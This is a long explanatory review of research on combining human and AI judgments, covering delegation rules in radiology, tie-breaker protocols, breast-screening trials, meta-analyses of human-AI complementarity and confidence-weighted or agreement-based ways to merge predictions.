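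Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two errors. First, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. In the model that best fits the data, they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own about 88%. That error explains why they gained so little from confident predictions, but it can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm, because someone who moves too short a distance in the right direction still ends up better off.

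The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI predicts 30%. If she treats that prediction as independent evidence, it seems to confirm her suspicion because it is well above 10%, and with the weights above she would raise her estimate to about 50%. But the AI probably responded to the same shadow, so its 30% may be a reason to lower her estimate. Consistent with this account, seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average.

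The researchers then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read each X-ray for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI's prediction. Perfectly rational radiologists would take part in 79% of cases if a missed finding cost $10,000. The argument for delegation therefore depends on the mistakes people make with advice, and training that corrected those mistakes would weaken it.

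No radiologist worked under this assignment rule. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read their share of the cases exactly as they read the full mix. It also relies on an AI model published in 2019, and the rule would automate more cases if the AI were more accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) have stated their main result more firmly over time. In the June 2023 abstract, they described the effect of AI predictions as not uniform. In the abstract of a later working-paper version, they wrote that the predictions do "not always improve performance", and in the August 2026 version, that they do not improve it on average. They have kept their recommendation to assign cases instead of assisting radiologists.

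Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, has since proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*). A hospital would have to find out how sure the clinician is before showing it, which means adding a human-first step.

### A test with fact-checkers

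Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested such rules with people in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with help from GPT-4o, which gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each level of probability, then compared this with how often the AI alone would be right. If the AI gives a 95% probability that a statement is true, and its probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right 95% of the time. If people who see that probability are right only 88% of the time, the system should decide such cases without them.

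The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability. Hiding that probability made no detectable difference. In a second round, the researchers tested five policies on participants, and the accuracy of each policy was within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted.

The experiment also provides evidence against selective advice. When people had to make every decision themselves, they did significantly better with the AI's probabilities than without them. The researchers calculated that showing every probability was the best policy, even though the uncertain ones added little. This differs from the radiology result, possibly because a radiologist and an AI study the same image, whereas a fact-checker may know things that a language model doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*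 (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, whether advice helps or harms people who treat it as independent of their own knowledge depends on how much that knowledge overlaps with the AI's and on how capable the AI is.

The two experiments also suggest different reasons why people underuse advice. The fact-checkers gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. If overconfidence is the usual cause, telling people how accurate the AI is won't help much, but showing them their own mistakes might. A 2026 study by Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, hints at this among radiologists too. Those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

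Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that if a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still give people some statements, but far fewer. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### What silence costs

Delegation changes the work people practice on. The doctor who receives only the 300 uncertain X-rays no longer sees the 700 on which the AI is confident, which probably include most of the plainly healthy wrists and obvious breaks. Harder cases may be better practice, but she sees fewer cases overall and loses the ordinary ones from which she learns what normal looks like. If her skill declines as a result, the assignment rule will keep sending her images based on her earlier, higher accuracy.

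Her expectations may also change. Once she learns that the AI keeps the easy images, she may look harder at every image she gets, or start to see fractures that aren't there. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that earlier work on assigning cases doesn't account for such changes in belief and effort. A rule based on how doctors read the full mix of images could therefore be wrong about how they will read the selected ones.

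People can also mistake silence for advice when an AI advises selectively. Suppose the system shows its answer only when it is confident, and the doctor has mostly seen it flag fractures. If nothing appears, she may conclude that the AI found nothing, even though its confidence was just too low to show an answer. She would then be falsely reassured about the images she most needs to examine carefully.

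The screen could instead say "uncertain", and show a different message when the AI has found no fracture or hasn't analyzed the image. The fact-checking experiment suggests that leaving out the exact probability does little harm. People did about as well when the AI showed three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", as when it showed exact probabilities.

To limit the loss of practice, a hospital can send the doctor a random sample of the images that the AI would normally decide, without telling her which they are. She gets practice on ordinary cases, and the hospital can measure her current accuracy and has a chance to notice if the AI starts failing on images where it is confident. In the example, the AI is right on 92% of those images and she is right on 76%, so using her answers on 50 of them would lead to about eight more errors. If the hospital keeps the AI's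 answers as final and uses hers only for comparison, the sample takes up her time but adds no errors.

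## Is it better to keep the two judgments apart?

Keeping the two judgments apart is often better, as long as the AI is not far more accurate than the people who work with it. In a reanalysis of ten datasets, a simulated tie-breaker protocol was about 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. If the AI is much more accurate than the people, they make the results worse by outvoting it.

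### The accuracy of a tie-breaker

Under the tie-breaker protocol, a second doctor decides only when the first doctor and the AI disagree. Suppose each doctor is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, add up the three ways in which the final answer can be right:

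accuracy = h·a + (1 − h)·a·h + h·(1 − a)·h

The first term covers cases that the first doctor and the AI both get right. In the second term, the first doctor is wrong and the second doctor sides with the AI. In the third term, the AI is wrong and the second doctor sides with the first doctor.

The doctor from the earlier examples (76% accurate) and the AI (80%) are both right on 608 images out of 1,000 and disagree on 344. A second doctor with the same skill settles 76% of those disagreements correctly, or 261, so the protocol produces 869 right answers, or 86.9%. With the AI's advice, the first doctor got 795 right. The 74 more right answers require 344 more readings, or between four and five readings each.

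This formula has the same structure as the one for advised decisions, except that the second doctor's accuracy, h, replaces both the rate at which an advised person takes right advice and the rate at which they refuse wrong advice. The result therefore depends on how well the second doctor reads X-rays, and nobody has to judge whether the AI can be trusted.

### When the AI does better alone

The protocol overrules the AI only when both doctors disagree with it. Overruling it helps when the AI is wrong and both doctors are right, which has a probability of (1 − a)·h². It does harm when the AI is right and both doctors are wrong, which has a probability of a·(1 − h)². The tie-breaker protocol therefore beats the AI alone if

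a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy at which the tie-breaker loses its advantage |
|---|---|
| 54% | 58% |
| 65% | 78% |
| 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

Suppose the hospital buys a new AI that is right on 95% of X-rays. With the same doctors, the tie-breaker protocol would be right on 924 images out of 1,000, compared with 950 for the AI alone. The two doctors would overrule the AI on about 84 images, and the AI would be right on 55 of them.

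As AI systems improve, they will exceed this limit first on tasks that people do badly. A hospital can raise the limit by choosing more accurate doctors to break ties. If the second doctor is a specialist who reads 90% of X-rays correctly, the limit rises from 91% to about 97%.

Shared errors lower the limit. *The hybrid confirmation tree* models them by treating the second person as copying the first person's answer in some share of cases and judging independently in the rest. The copying is hypothetical and represents errors with a common cause, such as a shadow that may mislead two doctors with the same training. If the second person copies in 30% of cases, the protocol's accuracy in the original example falls from 86.9% to 83.7%, and the limit falls from 91% to 85%.

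A hospital might keep the tie-breaker above the limit in case the AI gets worse. If a new scanner cut the AI's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the protocol would still get about 80% of images right, assuming independent errors, compared with about 75% for the advised doctor in the earlier example. The hospital would also see disagreements rise from 344 to 448 per 1,000 images, a sign that something had changed.

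### Ten datasets

Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker with AI advice using about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. Nobody in these datasets had worked under a tie-breaker protocol, so the researchers simulated it. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had answered without AI. Whenever the first person disagreed with the AI, the second person's answer decided the case. They then compared the accuracy of these simulated decisions with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

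| Task | When advised people saw the AI's answer | Gain from the tie-breaker, in points | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | After their own answer | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin lesions (Vodrahalli) | After their own answer | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | After their own answer | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin lesions (Chanda) | With the case, in a second round | 3.3 | 33% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | With the case, at least two weeks later | 2.2 | 20% |
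| Colonoscopy, non-experts | With the case, at least two weeks later | 1.1 | 25% |
| Fake hotel reviews | With the case (separate group) | 6.7 | 49% |
| News headlines | With the case (separate group) | 3.0 | 48% |
| Book reviews | With the case (separate group) | 2.2 | 22% |
| Beer reviews | With the case (separate group) | 0.3 | 30% |

The tie-breaker did better in all ten datasets, although the 95% interval includes zero in four of them. Berger and colleagues estimate a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). That figure depends heavily on the rearrest predictions, which were made by online participants and account for more than half of the cases. If each dataset counts equally, the average gain is 3.4 points across all ten datasets and 2.8 points across the four medical ones.

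The tie-breaker's gain also seems to depend on the protocol the advised people followed. It averaged 5.0 points in the three datasets where they answered first and 2.7 in the other seven, where they saw the AI's answer with the case. We would expect this if people cling to their first answers, but the tasks differed too. A hospital that already uses AI-first may therefore gain less from switching than one that uses human-first.

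### Why the tie-breaker did better

The two protocols settle disagreements differently. Berger and colleagues estimated how often each one led to the right answer when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Advised person | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: sided against it | 80% | 47% |

When advised people disagreed with the AI, they mostly kept their own answers. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but out of 1,000 cases, the AI was right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. At the rates in the table, tie-breakers would settle about 210 of these 340 disagreements correctly, and advised people about 175.

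Errors were not independent. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person was right 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

These rates also suggest that tie-breakers were not much better than advised people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, discrimination (d′) is about 0.48 for tie-breakers and 0.43 for advised people. They differed much more in bias (c), which is −0.31 for tie-breakers and 0.63 for advised people. If advised people kept the same discrimination but accepted advice as readily as tie-breakers sided with the AI, they would settle about 207 of the 340 disagreements correctly, which would nearly close the gap without a second person. This calculation is rough because it uses averages from very different tasks.

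Berger and colleagues blame both people's difficulty telling good advice from bad and their reluctance to take advice. A practical advantage of the tie-breaker is that nobody has to persuade people to accept more advice. But it carries some of the same risk as accepting more advice. The tie-breaker was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held, the tie-breaker would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases.

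### Explanations and people near chance

Berger and colleagues also compared the tie-breaker with 16 conditions in which people received explanations from the AI. They found that it did better than 11 of them, about as well as two and worse than three. That count overstates the tie-breaker's advantage. In three of the 11 conditions, people saw an explanation without the AI's answer, so they had no answer to accept or reject. In the other eight, the 95% interval excluded zero only for the dermatologists in the Chanda dataset.

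All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, on which people working alone were barely better than chance. Participants who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the tie-breaker. A second person who is almost guessing can't reliably settle a disagreement. The AI was also 87% accurate, far above the limit of about 52% for these people.

### Who should break the tie

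In the five studies where the same people judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups by their accuracy without AI. The table shows how many points the tie-breaker gained or lost compared with giving the first person advice.

| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
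| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Berger and colleagues suggest having junior doctors read first and senior doctors settle the disagreements, which makes sense because the senior doctors would see only a minority of cases. But the gains in the last column are probably too large, because the researchers sorted people using the same unaided answers that they then used in the simulation. In the deepfake dataset, each person judged only about ten videos on average, so some of the "strong" people were probably just lucky, and their lucky answers also raised the simulated accuracy.

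### What the simulation leaves out

The people in these datasets didn't know their answers would count as part of a tie-breaker. In a hospital, a doctor who knows a colleague will settle disagreements may read images less carefully. The colleague will also realize that every image she receives is disputed, and she may take longer over it or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

The simulation may also underestimate how well the protocol works in some datasets. For the news headlines and colonoscopies, the researchers counted an "unsure" answer from the AI as wrong. If the first person was also wrong, the simulation counted the person and the AI as agreeing, and the error went uncorrected. A real system could ask a second person to judge every case where the AI was unsure.

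Advised decisions also used fewer people, one each compared with an average of 1.2 to 1.5 for the tie-breaker. The comparison doesn't show what a hospital would gain by spending the same extra time on advised decisions, for example by having a second doctor review cases where the first rejected the AI's advice.

### Three people without AI

Some medical services already have several people judge each case, so a useful comparison for the tie-breaker is a majority vote among three doctors. Two doctors judge each case, and a third decides if they disagree. If their errors are independent and each doctor is right with probability h, the vote's accuracy is h² + 2h²(1 − h). Doctors who are right 76% of the time would reach 85.5%, using an average of 2.36 doctor readings per image. The tie-breaker would reach 86.9% with 1.34 doctor readings, because it replaces one of the doctors with a slightly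 more accurate AI.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* tested this on six datasets, two each on skin cancer and geopolitical forecasting and one each on deepfakes and rearrest. The tie-breaker was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than 15-person votes in all six datasets. The benefit of larger groups was limited because people tended to make the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more similar to one another's than to the AI's.

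But the tie-breaker was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. For the rearrest predictions, the "AI" was a simple statistical formula that used only a person's age and number of earlier offenses. It was only slightly more accurate than people, yet they made its results worse by outvoting it. If the errors had been independent, the protocol should have improved on an AI that close to human accuracy, so shared errors probably explain the loss.

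The researchers first chose the AI's cutoff for a "yes" answer to maximize the tie-breaker's accuracy on the same cases they used to test it. But the results held up when they chose the cutoff on some cases and tested it on others.

The cutoff also lets a hospital choose which errors to avoid. If the AI flags every image, a patient gets treatment when either doctor finds a problem, but if it flags none, both doctors must find one. Cutoffs in between let the hospital balance missed cases against false alarms, which is harder to do with a vote among people.

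### When the tie-breaker beat the AI

*Confirmation trees* (Andersen, Analytis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reported that the tie-breaker diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than either experts or the algorithm alone. In the 2026 paper's two skin cancer datasets, the algorithm alone was more accurate than the tie-breaker, so the result may depend on the particular images, doctors and cutoff.

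Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, had 12 radiologists each look for injuries on the same 427 knee MRI scans. They dropped the best and worst readers, leaving ten who were right on 81% of the scans on average. They then simulated the tie-breaker with an AI that was right on 82%. The combination was right on 87.7%, which also beat a stronger AI's 84.5%.

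The formula predicts about 90.6% for these radiologists and this AI, so shared errors probably lowered the result by about three points. The stronger AI was still well below the limit of about 95% for readers with this accuracy.

The tie-breaker was more accurate overall but missed more injuries. It caught 83% of the abnormal knees, compared with 95% for the stronger AI. It correctly cleared 91% of the normal knees, compared with 76% for the stronger AI. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing injuries might therefore prefer the stronger AI.

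### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening is one place to test this with practicing professionals. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and each judges whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centers send only disagreements to a further review, called arbitration, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how replacing the second reader with an AI from Google would affect screening. They used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it, both for the original two human readers and for the first reader with the AI.

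The final results were similar. The AI version caught 49.2% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for the human version. The detection rates are low because the cancers counted include those that appeared up to 39 months later. Using the AI reduced the number of initial human readings by 46%, even after counting women whose images it couldn't process, but increased arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the total reading time still falls by about 40%.

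The AI's most promising contribution was flagging many women whose cancers doctors later found between screenings or at the next screening, but the arbiters decided not to recall most of these women.

| Cancers found later | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Between screenings, flagged before arbitration | 15% | 32% |
| Between screenings, recalled after arbitration | 6% | 9% |
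| At the next screening, flagged before arbitration | 13% | 34% |
| At the next screening, recalled after arbitration | 6% | 8% |

In all, the arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, so accepting every flag would have meant many more needless recalls. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases where experts had marked the cancer's location, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so its flag was right for the wrong reason. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. The arbiters often had earlier mammograms for comparison, which the AI didn't analyze.

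This study doesn't test completely separate judgments, because the arbiters saw the AI's marks on the images. They could overrely on the AI or dismiss it, as anyone advised by an AI can. Warren and colleagues argue that arbitration would work this way in a clinic. An arbiter who didn't see the marks might be less biased, but would have no help finding a small cancer that the first reader had missed.

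The loss at arbitration is also a reason to be careful with results measured before that step. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), replacing one reader with AI raised the cancer detection rate by 18% to 20% before arbitration. Some of that gain could disappear once people review the cases the AI has flagged.

Screening can still find more cancers when an AI is added without removing a human reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a live test in which the AI sent 1,345 extra cases to human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

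In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found more cancers than two radiologists, according to Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023). The AI and the radiologists first read the mammograms separately, so the study supports using AI as an independent reader. It is weaker evidence for the tie-breaker, because a positive reading from any one reader could lead to further review.

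The largest randomized evidence comes from the MASAI trial (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*), which assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rate of cancers found between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, which is a weaker result than the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline.

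The MASAI trial did not keep the two judgments apart. The AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas for them, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity*. The trial is good evidence for a mix of triage and advice, which reduced the radiologists' workload by 44%. To test whether separation itself helps, a trial would need to use the same AI and the same number of readers in both groups, and vary only whether the readers see the AI's answer before giving their own.

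## When do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

In experiments, people with an AI's help do better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. A combination can beat both if the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases and something, such as a reliable confidence score, shows which of them to trust. The more the AI outperforms the person, the less the person can add.

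### Two different comparisons

With advice, the doctor from the earlier examples is 79.5% accurate, which is better than her 76% alone but worse than the AI's 80%. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement over the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement over both the person alone and the AI alone "human-AI synergy", which is the same as complementarity.

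If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital mainly needs to know whether the AI improves on the doctor alone. If the hospital is allowed to use the AI alone, it also needs to know whether the doctor improves on the AI. Many experiments don't allow this second comparison because nobody measured how well the AI did by itself.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built an automated version of this analysis for generative AI, described in *AutoAnalysis*. Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a shortfall of 2.3 points.

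| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |

The 2024 figures describe older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people's oversight of AI, notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The update, which drew on almost entirely new experiments, found a shortfall again. The update's larger figure doesn't show that people are getting worse at working with AI, because the two confidence intervals overlap widely and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the new shortfall to −0.20.

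Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured the AI alone, and those 54 may not be typical. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage as a sanity check, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include.

Both meta-analyses also use a baseline that chance tends to inflate. Suppose a person and an AI are both truly right 80% of the time, but chance moves each one's measured score by about 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will then average nearly 82%, so a pair that is also right 80% of the time will seem to fall short. This matters most when the two are about equally accurate, and is unlikely to explain the large shortfalls that occur when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

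In the 2024 review, people and AI together did worse than the better partner on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, as it was based on only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts, whereas on most decision tasks both partners do the whole job and the person then picks an answer.

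In the 2026 data, the AI was much better than people at decision tasks but about as good as them at creation tasks. If the same was true in the older experiments, this difference in relative ability explains part of the contrast between the two kinds of task.

The update gives some support to dividing the work, since combinations did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

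### Why a weaker AI can make the pair look better

In the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI. They cite an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

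| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly in the review task, compared with 69% if they had always sided with the AI. In the bird task, they settled about 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. These results fit the explanation well.

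But the same pattern can appear when people's judgment doesn't change. Suppose the hospital replaces its AI with one that is right on only 72% of X-rays, and the doctor accepts right advice and wrong advice at the same rates as before. She would be right on 77.6% of X-rays, which beats both her own 76% and the AI's 72%. With the better AI she was right on 79.5%, just short of complementarity. The hospital would gain complementarity but make 19 more mistakes per 1,000 X-rays, so it shouldn't choose an AI by whether the doctor and AI together beat each one alone.

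### The most a combination could gain

If a rule picks either the person's answer or the AI's, the possible gain depends on how often exactly one of them is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports results from which this frequency can be calculated. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answered questions on general knowledge, long texts, science and detecting deception. The table covers 122 questions on which the AI was least confident, and counts people as right if their most common answer was right.

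| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| People wrong | 22 | 57 | 79 |
| Total | 46 | 76 | 122 |

Any rule for choosing between the two answers will get the 24 questions in the top left right, since both answers are correct, and will miss the 57 in the bottom right. A perfect rule would also get the other 41 right, for a total of 65, or 53%. This is 19 more than the AI gets alone, because people got 19 questions right that the AI got wrong. If people's errors and the AI's had been independent, a perfect rule would have got about 73 right. The actual total is eight lower because some questions were hard for both people and the AI.

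The AI answered 69% of all the questions correctly, and people answered 50% correctly. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right on about 78%.

The best rule that Xu and colleagues tested for choosing between people's answers and the AI's reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. The rules compared the AI's confidence, and in some versions the people's, with cutoffs learned from other questions. They used the AI's answer at least 93% of the time. They rarely identified the questions where people would have done better, because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

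People and the AI also differed in some of the most useful ways on those questions. In one set, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. A rule based on the kind of threat might have done better than one based on confidence, but the researchers didn't test this. The study was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably, and expert participants might have known the answers to more of the questions the AI got wrong.

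### Showing two answers or splitting the question

A pair can do better than a perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, because seeing the AI's work can lead the person to an answer that neither would have given alone. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The 122 questions included 11 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. Neither the AI nor the majority of unaided people got any of these 11 right, but when people saw the AI's two answers, the majority got two right.

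Across all 122 questions, seeing the two answers raised the average person's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The smaller gain was not statistically significant.

The researchers interpret this difference as overreliance. They also found that people tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. But on questions where the AI was wrong, people did slightly better with its suggestions than without them. This shows that the two answers didn't lead people into new mistakes, though they didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes either.

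In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. It then combined all the answers. The gains were not concentrated on questions where the AI had been right, so this condition showed less sign of overreliance. The paper attributes this to people not seeing the AI's answers, but according to its description of the method they did see them, so the cause is unclear.

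Splitting the questions also made the final answers less accurate. They were right on 29.5% of the questions, compared with 35.2% for the majority answer among unaided people. Splitting helped with looking up facts, where each smaller question could be answered separately. It failed on all 17 deception questions because the AI broke down the topic of the conversation instead of the question about deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the chatbot in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. When a task is divided, someone therefore needs to check that the parts together still address the original question.

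### Weighing both answers by confidence

A formula can also combine two answers instead of choosing one. In the method of Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, the person and the AI each answer separately and state their confidence. Each answer becomes a number, positive for one option and negative for the other, and larger if the confidence is higher. The formula multiplies each number by a weight learned from past cases and adds them up:

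evidence = b + wH·xH + wAI·xAI

probability of the first option = 1 / (1 + e^(−evidence))

Here xH and xAI are the signed confidences, wH and wAI are the weights, and b is a constant. A partner whose confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy gets a small weight.

Suppose the doctor answers "fracture" with a confidence of 90 out of 100, and the AI answers "no fracture" with a confidence of 60. If the weights are 0.02 for the doctor and 0.04 for the AI, and the constant is zero, the evidence is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. The probability of a fracture is then 35%, so the combined answer is "no fracture". If the AI's confidence were only 30, the evidence would be 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and the probability 65%, so the combined answer would be "fracture". The formula determines the answer in both cases, so the doctor doesn't have to decide whether to trust the AI.

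Yáñez and colleagues tested teams of people and language models on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. In each pair, one abstract was real and the other had altered results, and the task was to pick the real one. They used 503 judgments from 171 neuroscientists and the answers of three Llama 2 models. The models did slightly better than the neuroscientists, but adding a person improved each of the seven possible teams of one or more models.

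This shows that a less accurate partner can still help. However, the seven teams share the same models and human judgments, so their results are not independent. The researchers also avoided the strongest models available, because teaming up may not help when one partner is much more accurate than the other. A hospital would need past cases with known answers to learn the weights, and new ones whenever the AI or the doctors changed.

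### Groups of doctors and AI systems

Larger mixed groups work on the same principle. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers led by Nikolas Zöller compared diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. They simulated groups by combining answers that members had given separately. AI-only groups outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but mixed groups were more accurate than either human-only or AI-only groups. When the models failed, people often knew the right diagnosis.

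The advantage was greatest on open-ended questions, probably because two wrong answers are less likely to match when there are many possible answers. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so when the doctor and the AI agree, they are right only 69% of the time. With 20 equally tempting wrong diagnoses, they are right about 98% of the time when they agree. Real cases are less favorable, since one wrong diagnosis is often much more tempting than the others. Still, agreement on an open-ended question can indicate which answer to trust even when confidence scores are poor.

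These groups, like the tie-breaker protocol, keep the judgments separate, so their results don't show what would happen if the doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and discussed them. The cases were also written summaries, so nobody had to decide what to ask a patient.

### Exchanging predictions until they agree

Agreement protocols let the person and the AI respond to each other in a restricted way. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which the two take turns stating a prediction until their predictions are close. The idea goes back to Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly continue to disagree about a probability.

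Suppose an AI has analyzed a wrist X-ray and puts the chance of a fracture at 30%. The doctor has also pressed on the wrist and found a sore spot, so she answers 60%. Her answer suggests she has evidence the AI lacks, so the AI raises its estimate to 50%. It stays below 60% because details of the image still count against a fracture. She may then revise her own estimate, and so on, without either of them having to explain the evidence behind a number.

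Perfect rationality is an unrealistic assumption, so Collina and colleagues instead require a form of calibration. Each partner's predictions must match the actual rates, even among cases where the other has just made a particular prediction. For example, among all the cases where the AI predicted a 30% chance of a fracture and the doctor then predicted 60%, about 60% must be fractures.

If her answers meet this condition exactly, then

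average squared error of the AI's predictions = average squared error of her answers + average squared gap between them

So whenever the two are far apart, the latest answers are more accurate than the ones they respond to. A gap of 0.3 on every case would lower the average squared error by 0.09. That error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't last. The proof shows that the two will nearly agree on most cases after a limited number of rounds, and that their final predictions will be about as accurate as either one's first predictions, or better. By this argument, coming within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases could take up to 1,000 rounds, although most conversations should end much sooner.

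Agreement doesn't guarantee that the pair has used everything it knows. Suppose the doctor sees one tossed coin, the AI sees another, and they have to predict whether the two match. Neither toss helps alone, so both say 50% and agree at once, though together they have the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina et al., 2025) proves that when information that is useful in combination is also at least somewhat useful to one partner alone, the final predictions are nearly as good as those of the best rule, within a certain class, that could see both partners' information.

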